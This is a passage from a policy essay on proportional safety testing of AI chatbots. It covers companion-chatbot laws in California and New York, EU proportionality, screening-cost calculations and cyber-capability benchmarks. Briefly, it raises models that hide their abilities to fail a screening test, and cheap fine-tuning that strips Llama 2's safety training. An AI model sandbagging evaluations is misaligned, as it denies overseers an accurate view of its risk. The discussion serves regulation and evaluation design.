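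Longer conversations may explain part of the trend, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each conversation the score of its worst reply. If each reply had a 3% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, a conversation with five replies would be high-risk about 14% of the time, and one with ten replies about 26% of the time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may sustain longer conversations and refuse less, among other possible causes. People may also have trusted newer models with harder questions. The trend remained after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question, but they can't fully separate the effect of each model from the effect of the period in which people used it.

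Both results could be right, because a better model can still be involved in more harm if people bring more of their problems to it. Weilnhammer and colleagues kept the users the same and changed the model, which is the fairer way to compare models. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella observed models and users changing together, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know about premise 4.

The health study has limits too. Its participants were crowdworkers willing to sell their histories, an AI model judged the conversations, and nobody checked whether anyone came to harm. One author read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. In 56 of them, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down an urgent problem.

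Advice can also seem safe in a single conversation but be unsafe for that particular user. When the researchers gave the judge a profile of what the user had revealed earlier, the share of 5,657 conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. A fasting plan may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder the previous month.

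The donated histories also give some idea of how badly a provider could misjudge its users' needs. About one in 50 conversations in Brazil were about emotional wellbeing, compared with about one in 800 in Nigeria, with the same product. Most of these were presumably not crises, but a provider that used the Nigerian data to predict Brazilian use would still have underestimated such conversations by a factor of about 17. Premise 3 assumes that providers can make such predictions before release.

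### What California now requires

EU law puts ordinary companion apps in a tier that requires transparency but not safety tests. California and New York instead have laws for chatbots that can act as companions.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Mondaq (2026) describes the covered chatbots as designed to engage users socially, but the law firm ZwillGen points out that the law requires only that a chatbot be capable of this. ZwillGen's reading fits the wording better, and under it SB 243 probably covers most general-purpose chatbots, whatever their makers intended them for.

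Under SB 243, operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The law doesn't require a risk assessment or an audit. A 2025 version of the bill included regular independent audits, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, but the final text omits them.

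From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This could give the public its first regular figures on how often people in crisis turn to these products, but the number is easy to misread. Suppose a companion app and a general assistant each have 1,000 users in crisis. At the referral rates found in MIRROR-Eval, the companion app's operator would report 54 referrals and the general assistant's operator would report 829. A reader might wrongly conclude that the companion app had fewer users in danger.

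SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, adds the missing tests for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. It uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and most of it applies only to operators that allow users under 18. Colleges are exempt when they offer a chatbot only for education, and employers are exempt when they offer one only to their own staff.

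The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires an operator to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must cover foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. The operator must describe its methods and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify running no other evaluations. It must also take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

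These rules address several of the weaknesses of a tier based on declared use. They are based on what a chatbot can do socially, require someone to examine foreseeable harm, and treat an update that materially changes performance as a reason for a new assessment. An operator can cover several comparable chatbots in one assessment, which seems reasonable for hundreds of characters that share a model. However, the law sets no pass mark and doesn't require simulated users or long conversations. An operator that could justify the choice might satisfy the law with single questions that miss most of what Weilnhammer and colleagues found.

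An independent auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before an operator's first public release if that is later. According to National Law Review, audits must follow every two years and before any substantial change that increases the risk to children. The operator must send a summary to the state's attorney general and publish a shorter one. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million have an exemption until 2032, which National Law Review mentions in connection with the summaries, not the audits. The auditor examines whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, so an operator could pass even if some of its chatbot's conversations are bad.

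SB 1119 also turns off long-term memory and push notifications for children by default, and limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Adults get much less protection. The worst combination in MIRROR-Eval was Bully Cheerleader talking to the elderly widow who had described a plan, with 33.4 flags per conversation. SB 1119's assessment would not have to cover her, although SB 243's crisis protocol applies to users of any age.

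### New York's ban on unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which makes it broader than California's laws. It adds to an earlier New York law that requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a person and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

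The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists 12 kinds of unsafe chatbot feature. These include claiming to be human or to have a personal relationship with the user, flattering the user, encouraging secrecy, and producing content that promotes self-harm. An operator may offer these features only if it has checked the user's age and doesn't know the user to be under 18. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

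The act doesn't require a risk assessment or an audit, but it still gives operators a reason to test. It bans these features at any point in a conversation, and a company can't know how its chatbot behaves in the fortieth reply without testing it in long conversations.

| Law | Whom it covers | Customer-service chatbots | Risk assessment | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users of any age, with extra duties toward known minors until SB 1119 replaces them | Exempt if used only for that purpose | None | None |
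| California, SB 1119 | Mainly users under 18 | Same exemption | Before release and before substantial changes | First by January 2029 in most cases, then every two years |
| New York's 2026 act | Mainly users under 18 | Exempt only if unable to answer on other topics | None | None |

The two states' customer service exemptions would treat the museum's helpdesk quite differently. California exempts a bot that is "used only for customer service". If this refers to the operator's use, the museum is exempt no matter what visitors confide in the chatbot. If it also refers to visitors' use, one conversation about a divorce could threaten the exemption. The first reading is more practical, but it doesn't account for unplanned use. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the definition of a companion might cover ordinary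 website chatbots, so even a museum has some reason to check whether its chatbot is covered.

New York's exemption covers a customer-service chatbot only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", a condition that Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) also emphasises. The museum's written instructions make off-topic answers unlikely but not impossible. To rely on the exemption, the museum would have to test how well those instructions work and accept some legal doubt.

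Taken literally, the condition could also discourage a kind reply. If the helpdesk gives a crisis number to the girl who can't face going home, it has arguably responded on another topic. The museum shouldn't make its chatbot ignore her to avoid this. If the chatbot lost the exemption, it would still be legal as long as the museum kept the 12 features out of it.

### Vague rules and lost help

The first of two problems critics raise with these laws is vagueness. The Indian Express notes that New York's act doesn't define flattery or personal opinions. A museum's helpdesk chatbot that says "Great question!" or calls the dinosaurs its favourite exhibit might be breaking the rules if it isn't exempt. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the act leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

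One of New York's bans could make advice less safe. A chatbot talking to a minor may not use personal or health information it learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. This should make it harder for the chatbot to simulate a close relationship, but it might also stop the chatbot from remembering a teenager's eating disorder when she asks for a fitness plan. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that whether advice is safe can depend on this kind of context. SB 1119 handles the conflict better because its definition of long-term memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe.

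Strict rules may also take away something useful. In his veto message on an earlier bill, AB 1064, Newsom called the harmful conversations "abhorrent" but said he wanted an approach that didn't "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", according to the California Legislature's analysis. His concern has some merit because human help is scarce. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a global median of 13 mental-health workers per 100,000 people.

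The charity's night line is the hard case. If the chatbot remembers its teenage callers, SB 1119 probably covers it. The charity would then have to assess the risks before release. That seems clearly right, though the EU's rules wouldn't require anyone to do it. But the charity would also need measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, and it couldn't let the chatbot try to treat a caller's mental health unless federal regulators oversaw it as a medical device. The charity could probably comply by having the chatbot listen briefly and connect callers to a person. If nobody is available overnight, the charity might close the service, and the law would have removed a risky source of help without providing a better one.

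Industry groups object mainly to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis from that summer, the coalition complained that the duties were too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for startups. An audit every two years could be a serious expense for a small company. The objection is weaker against the risk assessment, since a team could run 120 simulated conversations, the number MIRROR-Eval used for each configuration, without training a model or special access to one. The team would still need clinicians to design the simulated users and check the results.

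### Whether the tiers or the tests are wrong

Fraser concludes from the Character.AI case that companion chatbots are not low-risk. Writing about Australia's plans for AI rules, he argues that the duties for high-risk systems should apply to companion chatbots and the general models behind them, and that regulators need the power to take harmful products off the market. The later studies support him on companion chatbots. A tier with no required safety tests is hard to defend for products with five or more harmful flags in at least three-quarters of their crisis conversations.

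These products don't necessarily need the tests that developers run on frontier models. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack wouldn't explain why Grok 4.3 did so much worse than Claude Sonnet 5 with suicidal users. The companion apps' results don't suggest that greater capability was the danger, either. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were among the least harmful products, so a regulator that tested only the most capable models could have spent all its effort on the wrong ones. The frontier tests are still necessary for other dangers, and the developer of a general assistant may have to run them as well.

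Moving a chatbot to the high-risk tier wouldn't guarantee the right tests, because the EU's rules for that tier let the provider choose its own metrics and thresholds. A chatbot could pass a test made up of single questions about self-harm without the company ever learning what it says fifteen turns into a conversation with someone who has started to believe that only the chatbot cares about them.

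The evidence better fits the second reading, that these chatbots need different tests, whatever the tier is called. Those tests won't always be lighter. For a companion app with millions of young users, they should probably involve long simulated conversations designed with clinicians, regular review of real transcripts and outside checks. General assistants need the same attention, because people already use them for emotional support and the results for Grok show that general-purpose chatbots aren't necessarily safe.

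The museum needs far less. Its staff could ask a clinician what a good reply to a distressed visitor looks like, run about 30 simulated conversations with such visitors, and read a sample of off-topic transcripts each month. If the widower's evening chats appear in that sample, the staff will know that people are using the chatbot in a way nobody tested.

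## Testing that starts light and escalates

The museum's modest testing plan is right only if its chatbot is as harmless as it looks. Among a thousand chatbots with equally innocent descriptions, a few will be closer in risk to the charity's night line. A regulator could search for those few by giving every chatbot a screening test, a light first test whose result decides whether it needs a more demanding one. Premise 3 of the argument for lighter testing, that someone can know the risk before full testing, would then rest on a measurement as well as on the provider's description.

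Mougan and colleagues make a legal and scientific case for this approach. Half of the 22 authors work for the European Commission, most of them in the AI Office. They wrote in a personal capacity, and the paper followed a workshop the AI Office held in April 2025, according to the European Commission (2026).

### What proportionality means in EU law

An EU authority has to keep the burdens it imposes in proportion to its aims. A speech published by the ECB (2021) traces this principle to Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. Courts usually apply it in three stages. *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from the administrative courts' association ACA-Europe, calls them suitability, necessity and proportionality in the narrow sense. Mougan and colleagues call the last stage balancing.

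In *Schräder*, a 1989 case about charges on businesses, the EU's Court of Justice held that when several measures would work, "the least onerous measure must be used" (*Principle of Proportionality*). In practice, according to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), the courts usually ask only whether an EU measure is manifestly disproportionate, and apply the stricter "least restrictive means" test to national measures. A developer who objected to one of the AI Office's tests would therefore have to show that it was manifestly disproportionate. The principle also limits only public authorities, so it doesn't govern how much testing the museum does voluntarily.

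For an AI evaluation, suitability means that the results tell the regulator enough about the risk. Mougan and colleagues judge this "informational value" by four criteria:

- **Realistic:** the evaluation reflects real conditions, such as messy inputs and missing information.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect a meaningful change in performance, which is impossible if every model passes or every model fails.
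- **Specific:** it measures abilities that matter for the risk in question.
- **Rigorous:** it is valid and reliable as a measurement.

Necessity means that a regulator shouldn't require an evaluation when a lighter one would work as well. Balancing then weighs what an evaluation would reveal against its burden. The €200,000 test from the earlier calculations might be the cheapest way to get a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw in the museum's chatbot, which would make it necessary in the legal sense. It would still fail the balancing stage because it is worth only €1,500 for that chatbot, so the regulator should settle for a weaker, cheaper test.

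Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests such as multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails, the evaluators can stop. If the results are unclear, suggest a higher risk or show that the test has become too easy, the evaluators move on to more realistic tasks, perhaps with tools or longer running times. They continue until they have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk. Because EU law contains a precautionary principle, Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to reaching that confidence, even if it takes more testing than the developer would like. The lighter-touch evaluations in the EU's Code of Practice follow a similar pattern.

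### Three cyber tests, from cheap to demanding

Mougan and colleagues examine a scenario in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare the three evaluations introduced earlier, some of which are much more burdensome than others.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2024), in *HonestCyberEval*, used a copy of the web server program Nginx in which the organisers of a competition had planted 14 flaws. They gave each model the file that contained the flaw and told it what kind of error to trigger. It had up to 15 attempts at each flaw. (Mavroudis is also an author of the *Science* paper that recommends this evaluation as a screen.)

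*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws for which organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. The team had to set up 25 real systems by hand, fill their databases and reproduce every flaw.

In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a model gets a whole codebase and a description of a known flaw in it, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The paper cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report.

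| Evaluation | Tasks | Burden | Best result in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | 14 planted flaws in one program | At most about $330 per model | 13 of 14 |
| BountyBench | 40 real flaws in 25 systems | Heavy manual set-up | 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting known ones |
| CyberGym | 1,507 real flaws in 188 projects | Over $40,000 and 1,000 hours on high-end AI chips for the whole study | 22.0% |

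These scores are for models that are now old. By mid-2026, frontier models could find many unknown flaws on their own, as Williams and Scurrell note in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026).

The larger evaluations also give more precise results. A model that solves seven of 14 tasks could have a true success rate between 23% and 77% (at 95% confidence). If it solves half of 1,507 tasks, the range is about 47% to 53%.

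Mougan and colleagues find a use for HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym, because each can provide information that the other two couldn't provide more cheaply. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, then BountyBench or even CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

### What passing and failing are worth

A model that fails with heavy guidance would probably fail without it, but success with guidance is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous. In BountyBench, for example, OpenAI's Codex agent running o3 exploited 47.5% of the flaws that testers had described to it, but succeeded only 12.5% of the time when it had to find a flaw first.

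Some invented figures show how unequal the two results are. Suppose 100 of 2,000 models could help with a real attack, and 95 of them would pass the easy test, as would 950 of the 1,900 harmless models.

- If a model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 5% to about 0.5% (5 out of 955).
- If it passes, the chance rises only to about 9% (95 out of 1,045).

This works only if the models that fail the test do so because they lack the ability. If 35 of the 100 dangerous models failed because they hid their ability or the testers set them up badly, a model that failed would still have a 3.6% chance of being dangerous, which is not much lower than before the test.

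Ristea and Mavroudis report several failures that would not reassure a careful evaluator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked out that a very long web address would crash the server but never wrote one that was long enough, so the attempt counted as a failure. Another model, o1-preview, refused some tasks but solved them on a later attempt. Settings also affect scores in the harder evaluations. GPT-5's score on CyberGym rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when Wang and colleagues let it reason at length.

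A screening test also becomes less useful as models improve. Since o1-preview had already solved 13 of the 14 tasks in HonestCyberEval, every current frontier model would probably do well enough to need a harder test. HonestCyberEval could still rule out danger from a small model. The harder tests also need replacing, and some of CyberGym's creators have already built a successor. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 real flaws to test whether a model can discover a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it.

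In a test of a chatbot's behaviour, one cruel answer to a plain question about self-harm is strong evidence of a problem, but one kind answer is only weak evidence of safety. A light test therefore has to be harder than ordinary use for a pass to mean much. The museum's 30 simulated crisis conversations are harder in this way.

Mougan and colleagues explicitly leave several unsolved problems to later research: how to decide when two evaluations are equally effective, how much information an evaluation must provide to count as suitable, and how to reduce its burden without losing information. They also don't specify what score should trigger the next test or what level of confidence is enough to stop. The final choice requires "a scientifically grounded normative judgment", so two regulators could both follow the paper and still demand different tests of the same model.

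### Three rules for 1,000 chatbots

Suppose a low tier contains 1,000 chatbots and 20 of them (2%) don't belong there. A full test costs €200,000 per chatbot. The test is worth €1.5 million for each of the 20, the same as for the mass-market assistant, and €1,500 for each of the other 980. These figures are all invented.

If the regulator requires a full test of every chatbot, the tests cost 1,000 × €200,000 = €200 million. Their benefit is 20 × €1.5 million + 980 × €1,500, or about €31.5 million. If it requires no tests, the cost and benefit are both zero.

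Now suppose a €10,000 screen flags 80% of the misplaced chatbots and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and only flagged chatbots need the full test:

1. Screening all 1,000 chatbots costs €10 million.
2. The screen flags 16 of the 20 misplaced chatbots and 49 of the other 980.
3. Full tests for these 65 cost €13 million, which brings the total to €23 million.
4. The benefit is 16 × €1.5 million + 49 × €1,500, or about €24.1 million.

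| Rule | Cost | Benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for all | €200 million | €31.5 million | −€168.5 million |
| No tests | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Screen, then full test if flagged | €23 million | €24.1 million | +€1.1 million |

Screening comes out slightly ahead if 2% of the chatbots are misplaced. If only 1% are, the screen flags eight of the ten misplaced chatbots and about 50 of the others. The total cost is then €21.5 million and the benefit about €12.1 million, so the rule loses about €9.4 million and testing nothing would have been better.

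If q is the share of misplaced chatbots, the net gain per chatbot in euros is:

net gain ≈ 1,050,000 × q − 19,900

The fixed cost is nearly €20,000: €10,000 for the screen and an average of almost €10,000 for unnecessary full tests. The rule breaks even when q, the share of chatbots that are misplaced, is about 1.9%. At 5%, it gains about €32.6 million. Screening is better than fully testing every chatbot unless about 40% or more are misplaced.

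The dispute over lighter testing is largely about this unknown rate. Someone who pictures ticket helpdesks and grammar checkers will assume q is close to zero, while someone who has read the transcripts from companion apps may assume it is several per cent. They could agree on every step of the calculation and still want different rules. They might also disagree about the size of the harm, which affects the break-even point. It would fall to about 0.9% if each full test of a misplaced chatbot were worth €3 million.

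A regulator could estimate q by choosing low-tier chatbots at random and reading samples of their conversations, which would be much cheaper than testing them fully. The sample would need to be large, because even if six of 300 chatbots were misplaced, the true value of q could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Screening loses money at one end of that range and gains a good deal at the other.

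Better screening can make the exact rate less important. Suppose the 65 flagged chatbots first take a €20,000 intermediate test, which keeps 90% of the misplaced ones flagged and clears 80% of the others. About 24 would remain for the full test. The total cost would fall to about €16.1 million and the benefit to €21.6 million, so the net gain would rise from €1.1 million to about €5.5 million. The rule would break even at a rate of about 1.4%. This is a good reason for a test between the cheapest and the most demanding, as in the cyber example.

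### Setting the tier by the highest of four criteria

A regulator could also screen chatbots on paper. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers that determine who may obtain an AI system. Anyone may use a Tier 1 system anonymously. Tier 2 can require registration and monitoring, and Tier 3 is for vetted organisations whose use is fully recorded. The proposal is about access, but a regulator could attach testing duties to the same tiers.

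Toh and Jain rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety)

Their criteria leave some room for judgement, but the museum's helpdesk and the charity's night line would probably get these ratings:

| Criterion | Museum helpdesk on a frontier model | Night line on a small, dated model |
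|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 1, because it only answers prompts | 1, for the same reason |
| Consequences | 1 | 1, because the listed fields don't include mental health |
| Use and safety | 1, or 2 until the museum supplies evidence of safety | 1, or 2 until the charity supplies evidence of safety |
| Resulting tier | 3 | 1 or 2 |

The scheme would put a museum chatbot that recommends the east wing in the same tier as AI for defence, and the night line at least one tier below it. The museum chatbot's purpose alone could not justify a lower tier, because Toh and Jain write that purpose "cannot lower the tier that capability demands". A regulator could avoid this result by rating the finished helpdesk instead of its model, but would then have to test how well the museum's instructions and filter hold up. Adding mental health to the list of consequential fields would correct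 the night line's tier.

Taking the highest rating prevents an average from hiding a dangerous feature. If the museum let its chatbot sell tickets, for example, the autonomy rating might rise even though everything else stayed the same. But taking the highest rating also causes more false alarms. If each of the four criteria wrongly flags 5% of harmless chatbots, independently of the others, together they flag about 18.5%. In the example with 1,000 chatbots, this would lead to about 182 unnecessary full tests (instead of 49), at a cost of more than €36 million.

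The provisional rating is the part of the proposal most worth borrowing. A system without evidence of safety can go up a tier until its operator provides some. For the night line, the charity would have to show how the chatbot responds to distressed teenagers, whereas under the AI Act it probably wouldn't have to show anything.

### What a cheap screen misses

In the three-rule comparison, the screen clears 935 chatbots, four of which are misplaced. That is about 0.4%, down from 2%, but those four will tend to be chatbots whose dangers the test's author didn't imagine. They would probably pass the same test again next year, while a different test with its own 80% chance of catching each one would be expected to find about three.

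*Safactory* (2026) divides safety evaluation into five levels, from single questions to tests that adapt as models improve, and finds that most evaluation software works at the lowest level. Several tools that generate new attacks automatically still judge only one exchange at a time. A screen built from these tools would miss the gradual problems that Weilnhammer and colleagues found in longer conversations.

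Testers also tend to imagine users like themselves. Williams and Scurrell argue that most AI evaluations assume a typical adult user, and that red teams of adult professionals test for failures they can picture. They propose simulating users who differ in how well they understand the system, how easily they can stop using it and how much harm could follow if they acted on an error. Experts such as child psychologists and specialists in ageing would then investigate any worrying results. The museum could simulate a nine-year-old who believes the chatbot is a person in the building, or an elderly visitor who forgets the last answer and asks again.

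The proposal is plausible, but Williams and Scurrell have not yet tested it. They leave it to future work to determine whether automated simulation, expert red-teaming and monitoring each find different failures, and they describe their categories of vulnerability as hypotheses that need testing.

A screen can also fail because it is run too late. Stelling and colleagues discuss a developer that uses light "early warning evaluations" and may run them more often when progress speeds up. They object that a jump in capability may already be too large for the company's safeguards by the time anyone notices it, and they prefer frequent tests on a regular schedule. The museum's six-monthly check serves the same purpose on a much smaller scale.

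### Who should run the screen

If the developer screens the model and the museum's contractor screens the finished helpdesk, both have a strong reason to want a good result, because a bad one means paying for a €200,000 test. Even without cheating, they can choose easy questions or decide that a borderline answer was fine.

If companies' own screens flagged only 40% of misplaced chatbots instead of 80%, and 2% of chatbots were misplaced, the rule would lose about €9.3 million instead of gaining €1.1 million. Using outside evaluators who charged €1,000 more per screen would use up nearly all of the €1.1 million gain, but the result would still be far better than with lenient self-testing. A cheaper option is for companies to run a screen the regulator has written, while outsiders repeat a random tenth of the screenings.

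Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers can assign their own, which is quick but leaves nobody to verify the result. Legislators can set thresholds, which have authority but are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body that certifies each tier from published evidence. Williams and Scurrell also want outside evaluators, and point to aviation, medicines and financial auditing. Both belonged to OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, so they know this work but may be inclined to value it highly. They acknowledge that evaluators can become too close to the companies that pay them, and that formal audits can turn into paperwork that makes nobody safer. Their remedies include rotating evaluators and protecting whistleblowers.

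Screening also costs operators money. In the example, the operators of the 980 correctly placed chatbots would spend €9.8 million so that the regulator could find 16 chatbots belonging to other people. For the museum, a €10,000 screen is poor value even if it works perfectly, since a full test would be worth only €1,500 to it. The screen is worth more to the public than to the museum, so a regulator that wants it should consider paying for it, or let a contractor who sells nearly identical helpdesks to 50 museums screen the shared parts once.

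### Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

Release can happen in steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends replaying known failures first, then running simulations and red-teaming. Next, the system runs in "shadow mode", where it works on real inputs but can't affect anything. A small group of users then gets access while the operator watches for problems. The museum could let staff read the chatbot's draft answers to real questions for a week, then offer the chatbot to one visitor in 20.

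If the museum has 100,000 conversations a year, a month of this limited release would cover about 417 of them. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 would almost certainly occur, and would reach about four people instead of the 83 it would reach in a month of full release. For faults as minor as a wrong closing time, the limited release is a good substitute for some testing. But a failure that happens once in 50,000 conversations would have less than a 1% chance of occurring that month, so the limited release can't replace the simulated crises.

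Some harms become visible only after release. A person can grow dependent on a chatbot over several months, and Williams and Scurrell argue that a fixed test before release can't detect this. An operator has to look at individual patterns of use, because averages can hide them. If the museum's chatbot has 274 conversations on a typical day and the widower talks to it for two hours, he raises the average conversation length by less than half a minute.

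A regulator shouldn't reduce testing in exchange for monitoring without checking that the monitoring takes place. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they used. They also cite research that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American medicines regulator had plans for monitoring after release.

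Incident reports extend monitoring beyond a single operator. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends them alongside capability evaluations to gather more evidence. A single museum would learn very little from them. At the earlier invented rate of two mishandled crises a year, if one in ten affected visitors complained, the museum would receive one complaint every five years. But 1,000 similar helpdesks renting the same model would produce about 200 reports a year, and somebody would notice the pattern if the reports all went to one place.

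Reports are an unreliable measure of how often harm occurs. The Stanford AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but Williams and Scurrell believe these figures are far too low because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet and laws require them to report only very serious events. They want regulators to add up milder signals too, and to give more weight to the severity of a case than to the number of cases when deciding how to respond.

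Being able to withdraw a chatbot limits harm only if someone withdraws it quickly. If a fault affects one conversation in 100, a museum that takes a week to notice the fault and switch off its chatbot will expose about 19 visitors to it. If the museum took 22 months to switch it off, as New York did with its business chatbot, it would expose about 1,800.

Developers cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Toh and Jain cite research in which less than $200 of computing undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2, so the developer's safety tests may not apply to a modified copy. These models need more careful testing before release, but they often don't get it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model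 families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

The charity can shut down its night line in minutes, but that doesn't help the teenager whose conversation revealed the fault. The next caller that night may find nobody there, so the charity also needs a person on call.
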